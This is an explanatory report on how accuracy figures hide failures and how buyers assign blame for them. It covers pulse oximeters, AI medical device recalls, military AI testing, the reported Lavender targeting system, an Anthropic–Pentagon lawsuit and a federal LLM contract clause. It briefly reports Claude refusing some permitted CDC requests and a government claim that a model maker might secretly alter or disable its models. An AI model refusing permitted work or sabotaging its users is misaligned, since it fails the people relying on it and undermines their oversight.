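### Malfunction reports, recalls and the hospital's contract

After a device is on sale, its maker must report to the FDA any death or serious injury the device may have caused, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions. These reports are not admissions of fault.

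The reporting system works better for broken hardware than for wrong answers. FDA rules define a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. If the specification is a sensitivity of 87%, a device that misses a case is arguably still performing as specified. The miss may also go unnoticed for years, until the patient's sight gets worse. By then, nobody may connect the damage with a photograph from an old check-up, so a program could miss far more than 13% of cases without producing many reports.

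Makers start most recalls themselves, and a recall can mean a software fix or a new warning as well as the removal of a product. A recall is useful evidence that something was wrong, but it does not prove that the maker broke a particular hospital's contract. Suppose a maker recalls a program because its sensitivity has fallen from 92% to 88%. A hospital whose contract promised 85% has no claim for breach on that ground, while one whose contract promised 90% has a good claim and would have had it without the recall.

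The hospital is enforcing a promise the supplier made voluntarily, so the federal bar on extra state requirements is less likely to block its claim. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), the Supreme Court held that a similar bar on state regulation of airlines did not stop passengers from enforcing an airline's own promises. Courts have disagreed over how far this applies to a device maker's written warranties after *Riegel*, so a hospital buying an approved device is safer putting its accuracy terms in a negotiated contract than relying on the label.

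A contract can also cover things that the FDA's review did not. The agency authorised IDx-DR for adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, so a hospital that uses it on other patients has to find its own evidence. The law also lets the FDA clear a plan for future changes along with the device, and the maker can then make those changes without a new submission. The hospital might want the contract to let it test each updated version on its own patients before switching.

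### How one accuracy figure hid a failure in pulse oximeters

The best-documented case of a cleared device working less well for one group of people is the pulse oximeter, which doesn't use AI. It shines light through a fingertip to estimate how much of the blood's haemoglobin is carrying oxygen. Skin pigment absorbs some of the light, and some oximeters read too high on darker skin, especially when oxygen is low. Researchers reported the problem in healthy volunteers in 2005, according to *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, and there were earlier reports.

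To measure accuracy, testers lower volunteers' oxygen in a laboratory and compare each oximeter reading with a blood sample. They square each error, average the squares over all the readings, and take the square root:

root-mean-square error = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²)/n]

The usual limit for a finger clip is a root-mean-square error of 3 percentage points. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so this measure is stricter than a plain average, but it still combines everyone's readings. Suppose 85% of readings are off by 2 points and 15% are off by 6. The average square is 0.85 × 4 + 0.15 × 36 = 8.8, and its square root is 2.97, so the device passes. It would pass even if all the 6-point errors came from people with dark skin, which would make it much less accurate for that group.

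The 15% share is realistic, because the FDA's 2013 guidance recommended including at least two dark-skinned volunteers or 15% of the total, whichever was larger. The smallest permitted study had 10 people, so two would have been enough.

Squaring also removes the sign of the error, though the direction matters to the patient. A reading 6 points too low may lead to unnecessary oxygen, while one 6 points too high shows a dangerous 86% as a reassuring 92%, and the patient may go untreated.

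Sjoding and colleagues (2020), in *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, looked for that second kind of error in hospital records. They compared oximeter readings with arterial blood tests made within 10 minutes of each other in about 10,000 patients, who were either receiving oxygen at the University of Michigan or in intensive care at 178 other hospitals. When the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, they counted how often the blood test showed less than 88%, which they called occult hypoxemia (hidden low oxygen).

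| Patients | Hidden low oxygen, Black patients | Hidden low oxygen, white patients |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2020 | 88 of 749 readings (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 readings (3.6%) |
| 178 hospitals, 2014–15 | 160 of 939 readings (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 readings (6.2%) |

The rate for Black patients was about three times the rate for white patients in both sets. Pooling the two Michigan groups gives 5.3%, much closer to the rate for white patients.

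The study has weaknesses. It used recorded race instead of measured skin colour, and a patient's oxygen level can change within 10 minutes. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, a laboratory study of one company's devices, objects that Sjoding's team pooled several manufacturers, so the results cannot show which oximeters were at fault. The objection is fair, and it matters in court. A claimant has to prove that a particular product was defective, so a hospital would need results for the model it had bought.

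Later work has mostly supported the main finding. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found that oximeters missed low oxygen more often in Black patients on general wards in veterans' hospitals. Even when an earlier reading had agreed well with a blood test, a normal reading was less reassuring for a Black patient, so a doctor could not solve the problem by checking once. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that oximeter-based scoring detected roughly 20% fewer breathing events in Black participants than in white ones, which could make their sleep apnea look milder than it is.

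The resulting harm is harder to establish. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a review of published studies, concluded that hidden low oxygen is probably more common among Black patients, but found too little evidence for firm conclusions about differences in clinical harm. It found suggestive evidence that Black patients whose low oxygen went undetected received poorer treatment. Someone seeking damages would have to show that the error harmed a particular patient, using records that may contain only normal readings.

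### The FDA's draft limits for skin tone

In January 2025, the FDA proposed a much tougher test. The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft guidance, recommends a study of at least 150 healthy people and 3,000 pairs of readings. Testers would sort the volunteers by forehead colour into three groups on a ten-point scale, with at least a quarter of them in each group. The device would have to meet three criteria:

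- The root-mean-square error over everyone is below 3 points.
- The average error differs between any two of the groups by less than 3.5 points when true oxygen is between 70% and 85%, and by less than 1.5 points above that.
- The average error stays within the same limits across a wide range of skin colour, as measured by an instrument where the sensor touches the skin.

Each result must also meet its threshold after allowing for statistical uncertainty. For overall accuracy, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval must be below 3 points, so a measured 2.97 would almost certainly fail.

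The device in the earlier example would fail with the required mix of volunteers, even without a group limit. With 25% rather than 15% of readings off by 6 points, the pooled error rises from 2.97 to 3.46. The device would also fail the group limits if all its errors were overestimates, because the groups' average errors would be 2 and 6 points, which are 4 points apart.

But the group limits apply to average error, and errors in opposite directions cancel out. If a device read 5 points too high for half of one group and 5 points too low for the other half, its average error for that group would be zero. If its errors for everyone else also averaged zero, it would meet the second criterion. It might still fail on pooled error, but if a quarter of all readings were off by 5 points and the rest by 1.5, the pooled error would be only 2.8 points. To guard against this, a hospital should ask for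 the root-mean-square error in each skin-tone group separately.

The draft also tells makers to keep every volunteer and every pair of readings in the analysis, including invalid ones, and to report how many were incomplete. A rule like this would have made the 73 people without complete results in the IDx-DR trial harder to overlook.

None of this is in force yet. The draft is labelled "not for implementation", and even the final version would be a recommendation. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed the oximeter guidance only as "under construction". The agency has since moved it up to its second tier of priorities for fiscal 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

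Recommendations have not worked especially well so far. Sleep Review describes a study of clearance summaries from 1996 to 2024. Only 25% of those issued since 2016 contained any of 17 search terms for race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before the 2013 guidance. A summary can omit a test that the maker carried out, so the share of devices tested may be higher.

### The California lawsuit

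In November 2023, Roots Community Health Center, a clinic in Oakland, sued makers and sellers of oximeters in a California court without waiting for the FDA to act. It asked the court to stop sales or require warnings (Roots Community Health Center, 2023). The clinic's *First Amended Complaint* (2024) names 13 companies, including CVS, Walgreens, Masimo, GE HealthCare and Medtronic.

When Medtronic settled in October 2024, it agreed to give its California hospital customers labels and brochures warning that readings may be wrong for people with darker skin, Roots Community Health reports. Three companies that sell to consumers had also settled, and the case continued against several others. The full terms of the Medtronic deal were not disclosed, according to MedTech Dive. The settlement contains no finding that the devices were defective, and it leaves open whether FDA clearance would have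 protected Medtronic, though under *Lohr* a 510(k) clearance alone probably would not have.

The warnings may help patients, because a nurse who has read one might order a blood test. They also help the supplier in any later dispute with a hospital. The FDA issued a public warning about skin pigment in February 2021, so a hospital that buys oximeters today can hardly call the problem hidden, and a label on the box makes that even harder. If the hospital's contract requires only a pooled error below 3 points, the hospital is in much the same position as the Army in the Black Hawk case, because the product meets the agreed measure. The hospital could still ask for results for each group before its next order.

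### Recalls and missing evidence among AI devices

No AI device's failures in particular patient groups are as well documented as the pulse oximeter's, partly because few makers publish the results that would reveal them. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* examined 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled. Public documents reported a clinical performance study for only 13 of those 43. Of those 13 studies, one gave results by sex and two by age.

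Lee and colleagues checked 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found recalls for 60 of them, or 6.3%. Those 60 devices had 182 recalls, counting each pairing of a device and a recall number separately. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls. About 43% of all the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for 510(k) devices in general, and 108 were still unresolved when the study ended.

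Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after the researchers allowed for company type, medical specialty and clearance period. A later cohort study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, also found that missing clinical performance information was among the factors most closely associated with recalls.

Neither study proves that better testing would have prevented the recalls, because companies that test carefully may also design carefully. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls, which could reflect rushed launches, as Lee and colleagues suggest, or wider use and closer monitoring. A low recall count is also poor evidence of accuracy, since errors lead to a recall only if someone notices them. A cautious hospital would treat a clearance without published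 clinical results as weak evidence of how the program will perform on its own patients.

The FDA has been moving towards asking makers for more. In January 2025, it issued a draft guidance on AI-enabled software, described in National Law Review's *FDA Dumps Trio of Device-Related Guidances Prior to Administration Change*. The draft recommends that makers test on data representing the intended patients, report results for relevant groups, and, where needed to control risk, explain how they will monitor performance after sale. Taylor reports that the agency has moved the final version from its second priority tier for fiscal 2026 to the top tier for fiscal 2027. Like the oximeter draft, the final version would not be binding.

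Generative AI, which can produce free text instead of choosing from a fixed list of answers, is at an earlier stage. In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) asked how it should assess the risks of devices that use it, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the more than 500 comments it received gave widely differing advice.

### Whether stricter group testing delays useful devices

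Regulators have a serious reason not to demand results for every group before a device goes on sale. Federal law requires the FDA to ask for the least burdensome evidence that will answer its question. A study of 150 people costs far more than one of 10, and patients may have to use something worse while they wait for the results.

Industry makes this argument more bluntly. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device makers, but it accepts that rules can be too strict or too lax. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* reports that Lipnick, Ehie, Igaga and colleagues, who study oximeters, consider the new draft a great step forward but fear it could have unintended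 negative consequences without refinement.

Suppose 5,000 people with diabetes in one region get no eye examinations, and 1,000 of them have retinopathy. An eye-screening program with 87% sensitivity would find 870 of those cases. If the FDA held the program back for a year to collect more results by group, those 870 people would go undiagnosed for another year. If 100 of the 1,000 belong to a group in which the program catches only half of all cases, even that group would be better off with the program than with no screening, because it would find 50 of them.

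The calculation changes if the program replaces something better. If those 100 people had been seeing an ophthalmologist who caught 73% of cases (the best of three figures that Abràmoff and colleagues cite), switching to the program would leave 23 more of them undiagnosed. Even where there was no screening before, a false all-clear can do harm, because the person may then ignore blurred vision. So the argument about delay is strong for a device that reaches people who have no alternative, but much weaker for one that replaces an existing test.

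It is also weaker when the extra evidence is easy to provide. The FDA expects that some oximeters already on sale could meet its new criteria without substantial changes, Undark (2025) reports. Their makers would only have to submit the data and update the label, and the agency intends to review those submissions within 30 days. In July 2026, Philips received clearance for a finger sensor with a stated root-mean-square error of 1.6 points across diverse skin tones, according to *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026). If that figure is pooled, it could still hide a gap, but a much smaller one. Even if the sensor were perfect for everyone else, a group with 15% of the readings could have an error of at most 4.1 points, compared with 7.7 under a limit of 3.

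Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data, a middle option between holding a device back and releasing it with no further conditions. Patients would get the device early, and the maker would have a reason to finish the group study. But hospitals might build their routines around a device and then lose it, and that risk would put pressure on the FDA to extend the deadline.

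A hospital can set up a similar arrangement by contract. It might buy the eye-screening program now, send a random sample of "no disease" results to a specialist, and require the supplier to show within 18 months that sensitivity is at least 80% in each large group of patients. If the supplier missed the deadline, the hospital could stop paying or end the contract, whether or not the FDA had acted.

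## Whether military testing and approval shift responsibility for known failures

Unlike the FDA, which clears devices that other people buy, the US Defense Department writes the requirements for its own systems, pays for them, tests them and sends people to war with them. If a system then fails in a way its testers had already reported, the supplier can argue that the government knew about the fault and accepted it. The strength of that argument depends on which official knew, what that official approved, and whether the claim comes from the government or from an injured person.

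Suppose the Army buys a detector that uses a camera and a learned model to spot small drones approaching a base.

### From a requirement to a test report

A military requirement usually gives two values for each important measure. The threshold is the lowest result the service will accept, and the objective is the result it would like. For a drone detector, the Army might set a threshold of finding 90% of approaching drones and an objective of 97%. A detector that finds 92% meets the requirement, even though it falls short of the objective.

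The Pentagon replaced JCIDS, its long-standing process for approving requirements, in January 2026, according to the *Policies and Guides Change Log* of DAU, the department's acquisition university. The number in a requirement binds the department, not the supplier, regardless of who approves it. If the requirement says "90% in all weather" but the contract says only "90%", the supplier must deliver 90% to the Army but has no obligation to do so in all weather.

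In developmental tests, engineers check the product against its technical specification, usually under controlled conditions, and look for faults to fix. In operational tests, ordinary soldiers use it under realistic conditions. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance. For example, the detector might spot 95% of drones in an engineering trial but raise so many alerts about birds that soldiers ignore a third of its correct alerts and respond to only 63% of the drones.

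Federal law bars a major weapons programme from moving beyond low-rate initial production until it has completed an operational test and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has reported on it, but the report does not have to be favourable. It states whether the testing was adequate and whether the system is effective (its users can carry out the mission with it) and suitable (they can keep it working and maintain it safely).

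### Paid for, judged unsuitable and fielded anyway

A contracting officer accepts the detectors, the test office judges them, and a third official decides whether to field them. These decisions can contradict one another. Because testers need production units, the Army may have accepted and paid for its first detectors before the operational test begins.

The Air Force was already flying the Predator drone on operations when it held the formal operational test in October 2000. A year later, the Pentagon's test office reported that the Predator was neither effective nor suitable, partly because ordinary bad weather, including rain, limited its missions. Armed Predators were flying over Afghanistan that same month, and the Air Force kept buying the drone.

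A test office's negative verdict on a system does not prove that the manufacturer broke its contract, because the office judges the system against its mission rather than the contract. The verdict also doesn't undo the contracting officer's acceptance, though it can start the time limit for revoking that acceptance over a latent defect.

Suppose the contract promises that the detectors will find 90% of drones in rain. The Army accepts 40 detectors in March, reads a test report in September showing that they find only 58%, and accepts 60 more in November. It could argue that the fault was latent in the first 40 if a reasonable inspection in March would have missed it. It could hardly argue this about the other 60, because it had read the report before accepting them, so the fault could be patent in those.

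Fielding the first 40 detectors is weaker evidence for the supplier. If a commander uses a poor detector because the base has no other, that doesn't mean the commander agreed that it meets the contract. Military safety rules also require a named official to accept any serious hazard that remains in a system. That acceptance establishes who in the department took the risk, though the supplier would certainly want to use it as evidence in court.

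### When the hidden group is the weather

An overall rate can hide a failure among people who have moved house or have darker skin. In military systems, the hidden group is often an operating condition. Suppose the Army tests the detector in 500 trials:

| Weather | Trials | Drones detected | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 400 | 392 | 98% |
| Rain | 100 | 58 | 58% |
| All trials | 500 | 450 | 90% |

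The detector exactly meets a 90% threshold. Rain accounts for a fifth of the trials but 42 of the 50 missed drones. If r is the share of attacks that come in rain, then:

overall detection rate = 98% − (40% × r)

The detector would find 96% of drones at a desert base where r is 5%, but 78% at a coastal base where r is 50%. Its detection rate would fall below the threshold anywhere wetter than the test range, although the supplier delivered the same product to every base.

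Using the formula also requires knowing r in advance, and in war the enemy partly determines r. If attackers notice that their drones get through in the rain, they will wait for rain, and the detection rate will fall towards 58%. An average across weather conditions is therefore a worse guide to performance for a weapon than for most civilian products.

In other respects, weather is easier to handle than race or ethnicity. Testers can record it without asking anyone a sensitive question. A commander who knows about the problem can post extra lookouts when it rains, so reporting the 58% would be useful even if the supplier could not improve it.

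Testing every condition is expensive, however. The same arithmetic that gave 59 claims for each group of claimants shows that the Army would need 29 rainy trials without a miss to be 95% confident that the detector finds at least 90% of drones in rain. Testing all 24 combinations of four kinds of weather, day and night, and three kinds of terrain to that standard would take 696 trials. Some of that weather might not occur during the test. Testers can simulate some of it, but the result then depends on how closely the simulation matches real weather.

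### What the Pentagon's rules say about AI errors

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* contains the main rules for operational tests of AI. It took effect in December 2024, and the department's test office, DOT&E, still lists it as current policy on its page *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*.

The manual does not set a maximum error rate. It defines an AI system's accuracy as the percentage of correct predictions "over a specific dataset", which is an overall rate. The detector's 90% would fit that definition, and so would 98% if the dataset contained no rain.

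Other parts of the manual make that kind of mistake less likely. Testers must define the range of operating conditions and collect evidence across all of it. Test plans must include measures such as accuracy, precision (the share of alerts that are correct) and recall (also called sensitivity). The manual also suggests checking whether the test data contain the same combinations of features as the real environment. A dataset with rainy days and clear nights but no rainy nights would fail that check.

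Developers cannot see the final test data. The manual requires an independent dataset that shares no cases with the data used to build the model and includes unfamiliar examples. The program manager must also set criteria for retesting after fielding, because the model or its surroundings may change.

The manual tells testers to help write contracts that give them access to the supplier's training data and trained models. This should produce better tests, but it could weaken a later claim that a fault was latent, since the government would have had the means to find it. A supplier might also cite the manual as evidence of what a reasonable military inspection includes. If the manual requires evidence from every operating condition and the testers never tested in rain, the Army would have difficulty explaining the omission.

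These rules do not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, or to generative AI. The manual says it will cover them when test methods mature. The Pentagon has been using generative models for some time, so much of its current AI falls outside its most detailed operational test rules. For the engineering tests that come before operational testing, it has published guidance such as the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025).

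If the Army connected the detector to a gun that could choose and fire at targets by itself, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) would also apply. Among other conditions, it requires that a weapon has demonstrated "appropriate performance" under realistic conditions, according to Carahsoft's *Guidance DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a vendor's summary. That wording leaves the acceptable error rate to the officials who review each weapon. The directive also allows waivers, and the defence act for fiscal 2026 has a section on giving notice of them (AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*).

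A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and called for yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version appears to have come out by the start of December. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary asking how the department would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or sped up fielding.

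### Fewer people to write the test reports

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office that writes the operational test verdicts to cut its staff from 94 to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader) (Military Times, 2025). He wrote in his memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops.

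GAO, Congress's auditor, reviewed the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 to 30 within a month, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, for several reasons. That leaves nearly four programmes for each civilian post, up from about three. If the office still oversaw 265 programmes, it would have nearly six per post.

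Staff whose office had just lost half its posts told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, including some outside their expertise, and that the cuts increased the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls. They also feared that the services could use a faster purchasing route, the middle tier of acquisition, to avoid some operational testing. The cuts may have influenced these opinions, but the staff know the work first-hand.

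Hegseth has a point about delay, because a base with no detector is worse off than one with a detector that finds 58% of drones in rain. But the Army could field that detector quickly and still record the 58% detection rate, so speed is a better argument for early fielding than for having fewer people to record faults.

A missing report can hurt either side in a later dispute. If nobody recorded the rain problem, the supplier has no report to prove that the Army knew about it, and the Army has less evidence that the fault existed when it accepted the detectors.

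DSCA, the Pentagon agency that manages foreign military sales, also no longer requires a special waiver to sell major equipment that has not finished operational testing. It now directs the agencies handling the sale to tell the buyer about the risks instead. A foreign government that signs after hearing about those risks would struggle to claim they were hidden.

### When government approval protects a supplier from injured people

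Suppose the detector misses a drone in the rain and a soldier is badly hurt. The soldier has no contract with the supplier, and the Supreme Court's 1950 decision in *Feres v. United States* generally bars suits against the federal government over injuries connected with military service. The soldier could still try to sue the supplier, but the supplier may be able to rely on the government's approval of its design as a defense.

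The leading case is *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived the impact when his aircraft crashed into the sea off Virginia in 1983, but he drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward, against the pressure of the water, and that other equipment blocked its handle. A jury awarded $725,000 against the manufacturer, but an appeals court threw it out.

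The Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that federal law can protect a military supplier from this kind of claim. It sent the case back so that the appeals court could clarify how it had applied the defence. The supplier has to satisfy three conditions:

1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the United States about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

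Justice Scalia reasoned that choosing a military design often means trading safety against combat performance, and that the law protects the government from lawsuits over such choices. If juries could hold suppliers liable for those choices, suppliers would raise their prices and the government would bear the cost anyway. The third condition exists because the defence would otherwise reward suppliers for keeping quiet about risks.

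Justice Brennan objected in dissent that the court had created a protection Congress had declined to enact. He pointed out that Boyle's family could have sued if the company had sold the same helicopter to a commercial customer. Combined with *Feres*, the ruling can leave a soldier's family with nobody to sue.

A bare error rate is probably not precise enough for the first condition. Scalia gave the example of a government contract for an air conditioner that specifies the cooling capacity but not how to build the machine. If state law required a safety feature, the manufacturer could add it and still deliver the promised cooling, so the government's order would be no defence. Similarly, the supplier could add an infrared camera that works better in rain without breaking a contract that specifies only a 90% detection rate, so it cannot blame the Army for the lack of one.

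The supplier has a better case if the Army made the choice itself. Suppose Army engineers saw the 58% result, considered a version with an infrared camera, rejected it because it was too heavy for soldiers to carry, and then approved detailed specifications for the camera-only version. The weakness in rain would result from the kind of trade-off that *Boyle* protects.

A military official's signature alone may not shift responsibility away from the contractor. *Trevino v. General Dynamics* (1989) concerned the deaths of five Navy divers in a submarine's diving chamber. Navy staff had signed the working drawings, but the Navy had left the design to the contractor. The Fifth Circuit held that a rubber stamp is not approval, and the contractor remained liable. An official who signs off on an AI model after seeing only "90% accurate" has likewise given little more than a rubber stamp.

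Learned models make the first two conditions harder to apply. An official can see the design of a helicopter hatch in a drawing, but can't find a model's weakness in rain by reading its millions of numerical settings. The Army could still approve a particular sensor, training dataset, alert threshold and software version. If the supplier later retrained the model without approval, the new version might not conform to what the Army had approved, and the supplier could lose the defence.

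The third condition covers only dangers the supplier knew about, so a supplier that never compared its system's performance in clear weather and rain may have nothing to disclose. The False Claims Act is stricter because it also covers deliberate ignorance. A thorough Army test report can help the supplier too, because the supplier need not warn the government about a danger the government has already documented.

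Unlike *Spearin*, *Boyle* does not stop the Army from suing over its own contract. If the contract promised 90% detection in rain and the system fell short, the supplier would fail *Boyle*'s second condition, that the equipment met the specifications, and would also be in breach.

### Lavender: an error rate without a supplier

The most serious published claim about an accepted military error rate concerns a system that the military reportedly built for itself. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza for possible bombing. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

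According to his report, staff checked a random sample of several hundred of the system's targets and found it was right about their links to Hamas in about 90% of cases. The army then approved it for wide use, about two weeks into the war. At its peak, Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man.

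The Israeli military denied this account, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its information systems are tools for analysts, who must examine each target independently. No published test results resolve the dispute, and the 10% figure is based on the officers' accounts.

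If those accounts are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list, or 10%, were there by mistake. That number is uncertain, because a sample of 300 with 30 errors is compatible with a true error rate of roughly 7% to 14%, or about 2,600 to 5,100 people. It is not a count of deaths, since the army did not strike everyone on the list, and it does not include bystanders. Two of the officers said the army allowed the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant.

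The officers' descriptions of the mistakes suggest that some people were at much higher risk than others. Lavender reportedly flagged police and civil defence workers whose communications resembled those of militants, people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned. A 90% result from a random sample cannot show how often the system was wrong about civil defence workers, who may have been as rare in the sample as recent movers were in the benefits agency's test.

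According to the Guardian, Israel's own signals intelligence unit developed Lavender. If so, there was no sale, and therefore no supplier to breach a contract, no acceptance to revoke and no warranty to enforce. An accepted error rate therefore could not shift responsibility to or from anyone outside the military.

The people it targeted never agreed to a 10% error rate either. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that each target is a military one. A defender of such a system could fairly reply that the law does not demand certainty and that human analysts also make mistakes, perhaps more of them. But the defender would need an error rate for the analysts, which Abraham's report does not give, and would have to explain why only 20 seconds of checking was feasible. If an outside company had supplied the system, the army's knowledge of the 10% error rate might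 well have defeated a contract claim, but the army would still have had the same duty to verify its targets.

### Continued dealings as evidence in the Anthropic case

A 2026 lawsuit shows another way a military buyer's conduct can undercut its later complaints. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its AI model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In late February and early March, the government designated the company a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The government argued that Anthropic might secretly alter or disable its models.

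On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) relies partly on what the government did while it was expressing fears of sabotage. The day after the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official emailed Anthropic about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The government later discussed working with the company on its newer model, Mythos. Lin found this conduct inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage.

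The government argued that it would not have kept negotiating with Anthropic if it had wanted to punish the company for its public statements. Lin thought the record supported the opposite conclusion, since officials could have punished the company publicly while still hoping for a private deal.

This ruling was about motive, mainly under the First Amendment, and the government did not claim that Claude had broken an agreed error rate. The ruling therefore does not establish that a military buyer gives up its contract rights by continuing to use a flawed model. In an earlier ruling in March, Lin wrote that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). A buyer can have good reasons to keep using a product it distrusts, such as needing time to replace it, but it should record those reasons at the time.

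The case also included a real complaint about performance. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The government's lawyers later cited the incident repeatedly, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the record to show that the agency had suspected malice or negligence, or had been unhappy with the solution. A similar record would help a supplier respond to a belated complaint about errors.

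The Pentagon and outside cloud companies evaluate each new Claude model before the military uses it, and Anthropic does not supervise those evaluations. In its official record, the government did not discuss why the evaluations would fail to catch hidden biases or a decline in performance. A buyer that tests every version and then claims to fear undetectable flaws needs to explain what its tests would miss, though the government did not have to show that its tests were perfect.

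Anthropic had also told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. A military buyer that received such a warning in writing and used the model for that purpose anyway would find it very hard to call the resulting errors hidden. The warning would also help the supplier meet the third condition in *Boyle*, but the supplier would still have to show that the government had approved a reasonably precise design.

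## How current AI purchasing rules treat error

In September 2026, the US General Services Administration, which runs contracts that other federal agencies buy through, issued a standard clause for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The clause gives the government broad rights to test a model and stop using it, but does not appear to specify an acceptable error rate.

GSA's first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have covered AI in general. The second draft, which GSA published for comment in June in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), covered only LLMs. GSA announced the final version on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October, according to Inside Government Contracts, a law firm's blog. The final version is a deviation, a change to GSA's own purchasing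 rules that works as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking.

The clause applies when the government buys a product in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It probably wouldn't cover the benefits agency's classifier, because a program that only sorts claims into categories need not contain an LLM, and a state agency usually writes its own contracts. But suppose a federal benefits office buys an LLM assistant to answer its staff's questions about who qualifies for help.

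### Effort instead of a number

*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) says the clause requires the supplier to use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to prioritise accuracy and objectivity when users ask for facts. Will's paper and *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) both go through the clause's main performance terms, and neither mentions an error rate.

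A promise of effort is harder to enforce than a promise of a result. Suppose the assistant gets 12% of eligibility questions wrong. If the contract allowed 8%, the office would need a test large enough to prove that the error rate was above 8%. If the contract promised only reasonable effort, the office would also have to prove that a reasonable supplier would have done better. The supplier could respond with records of its testing and corrections, and it might win even if the assistant was useless to the office.

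The same sentence may go further where it says that the contractor "must acknowledge uncertainty" if reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The office could read this as an absolute duty, which would make every confident answer based on conflicting sources a breach. The supplier would reply that the words describe what its reasonable efforts should aim for, and that no LLM always recognises when its sources conflict. The supplier's reading seems more sensible, but the grammar leaves room for dispute.

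The notice duties are much firmer. The supplier must tell the government within seven calendar days about a material change that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails, or degrades performance or truthfulness. The seven days start when the supplier identifies the change, according to Zava. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the supplier evaluated it, and any harm the supplier found. Wiley adds that the supplier must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours.

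The office may find it easier to prove that the supplier kept quiet about a problem than that the assistant was too inaccurate. If a dated email shows that engineers found a serious decline on 1 April, and the supplier didn't report it until June, nobody needs to argue about what reasonable efforts require. A supplier that sent invoices in the meantime might also face a fraud claim for not disclosing the decline.

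However, a supplier that never measures accuracy will not identify a decline, so the notice duty will not be triggered. The duty also covers only changes, so it does not apply to a model that was poor from the start. It may not cover a slow decline either. If the error rate rises by half a percentage point a month, it will be six points higher after a year, although no single month's change looks material.

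### Testing, suspension and termination

The government can partly fill those gaps by running its own tests on the model. The clause reserves the government's right to run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors of its choice. According to Zava, the supplier must make best efforts to provide the tools, and the government can test the system as its staff use it. This matters because a model can behave differently once a supplier adds instructions, documents and filters.

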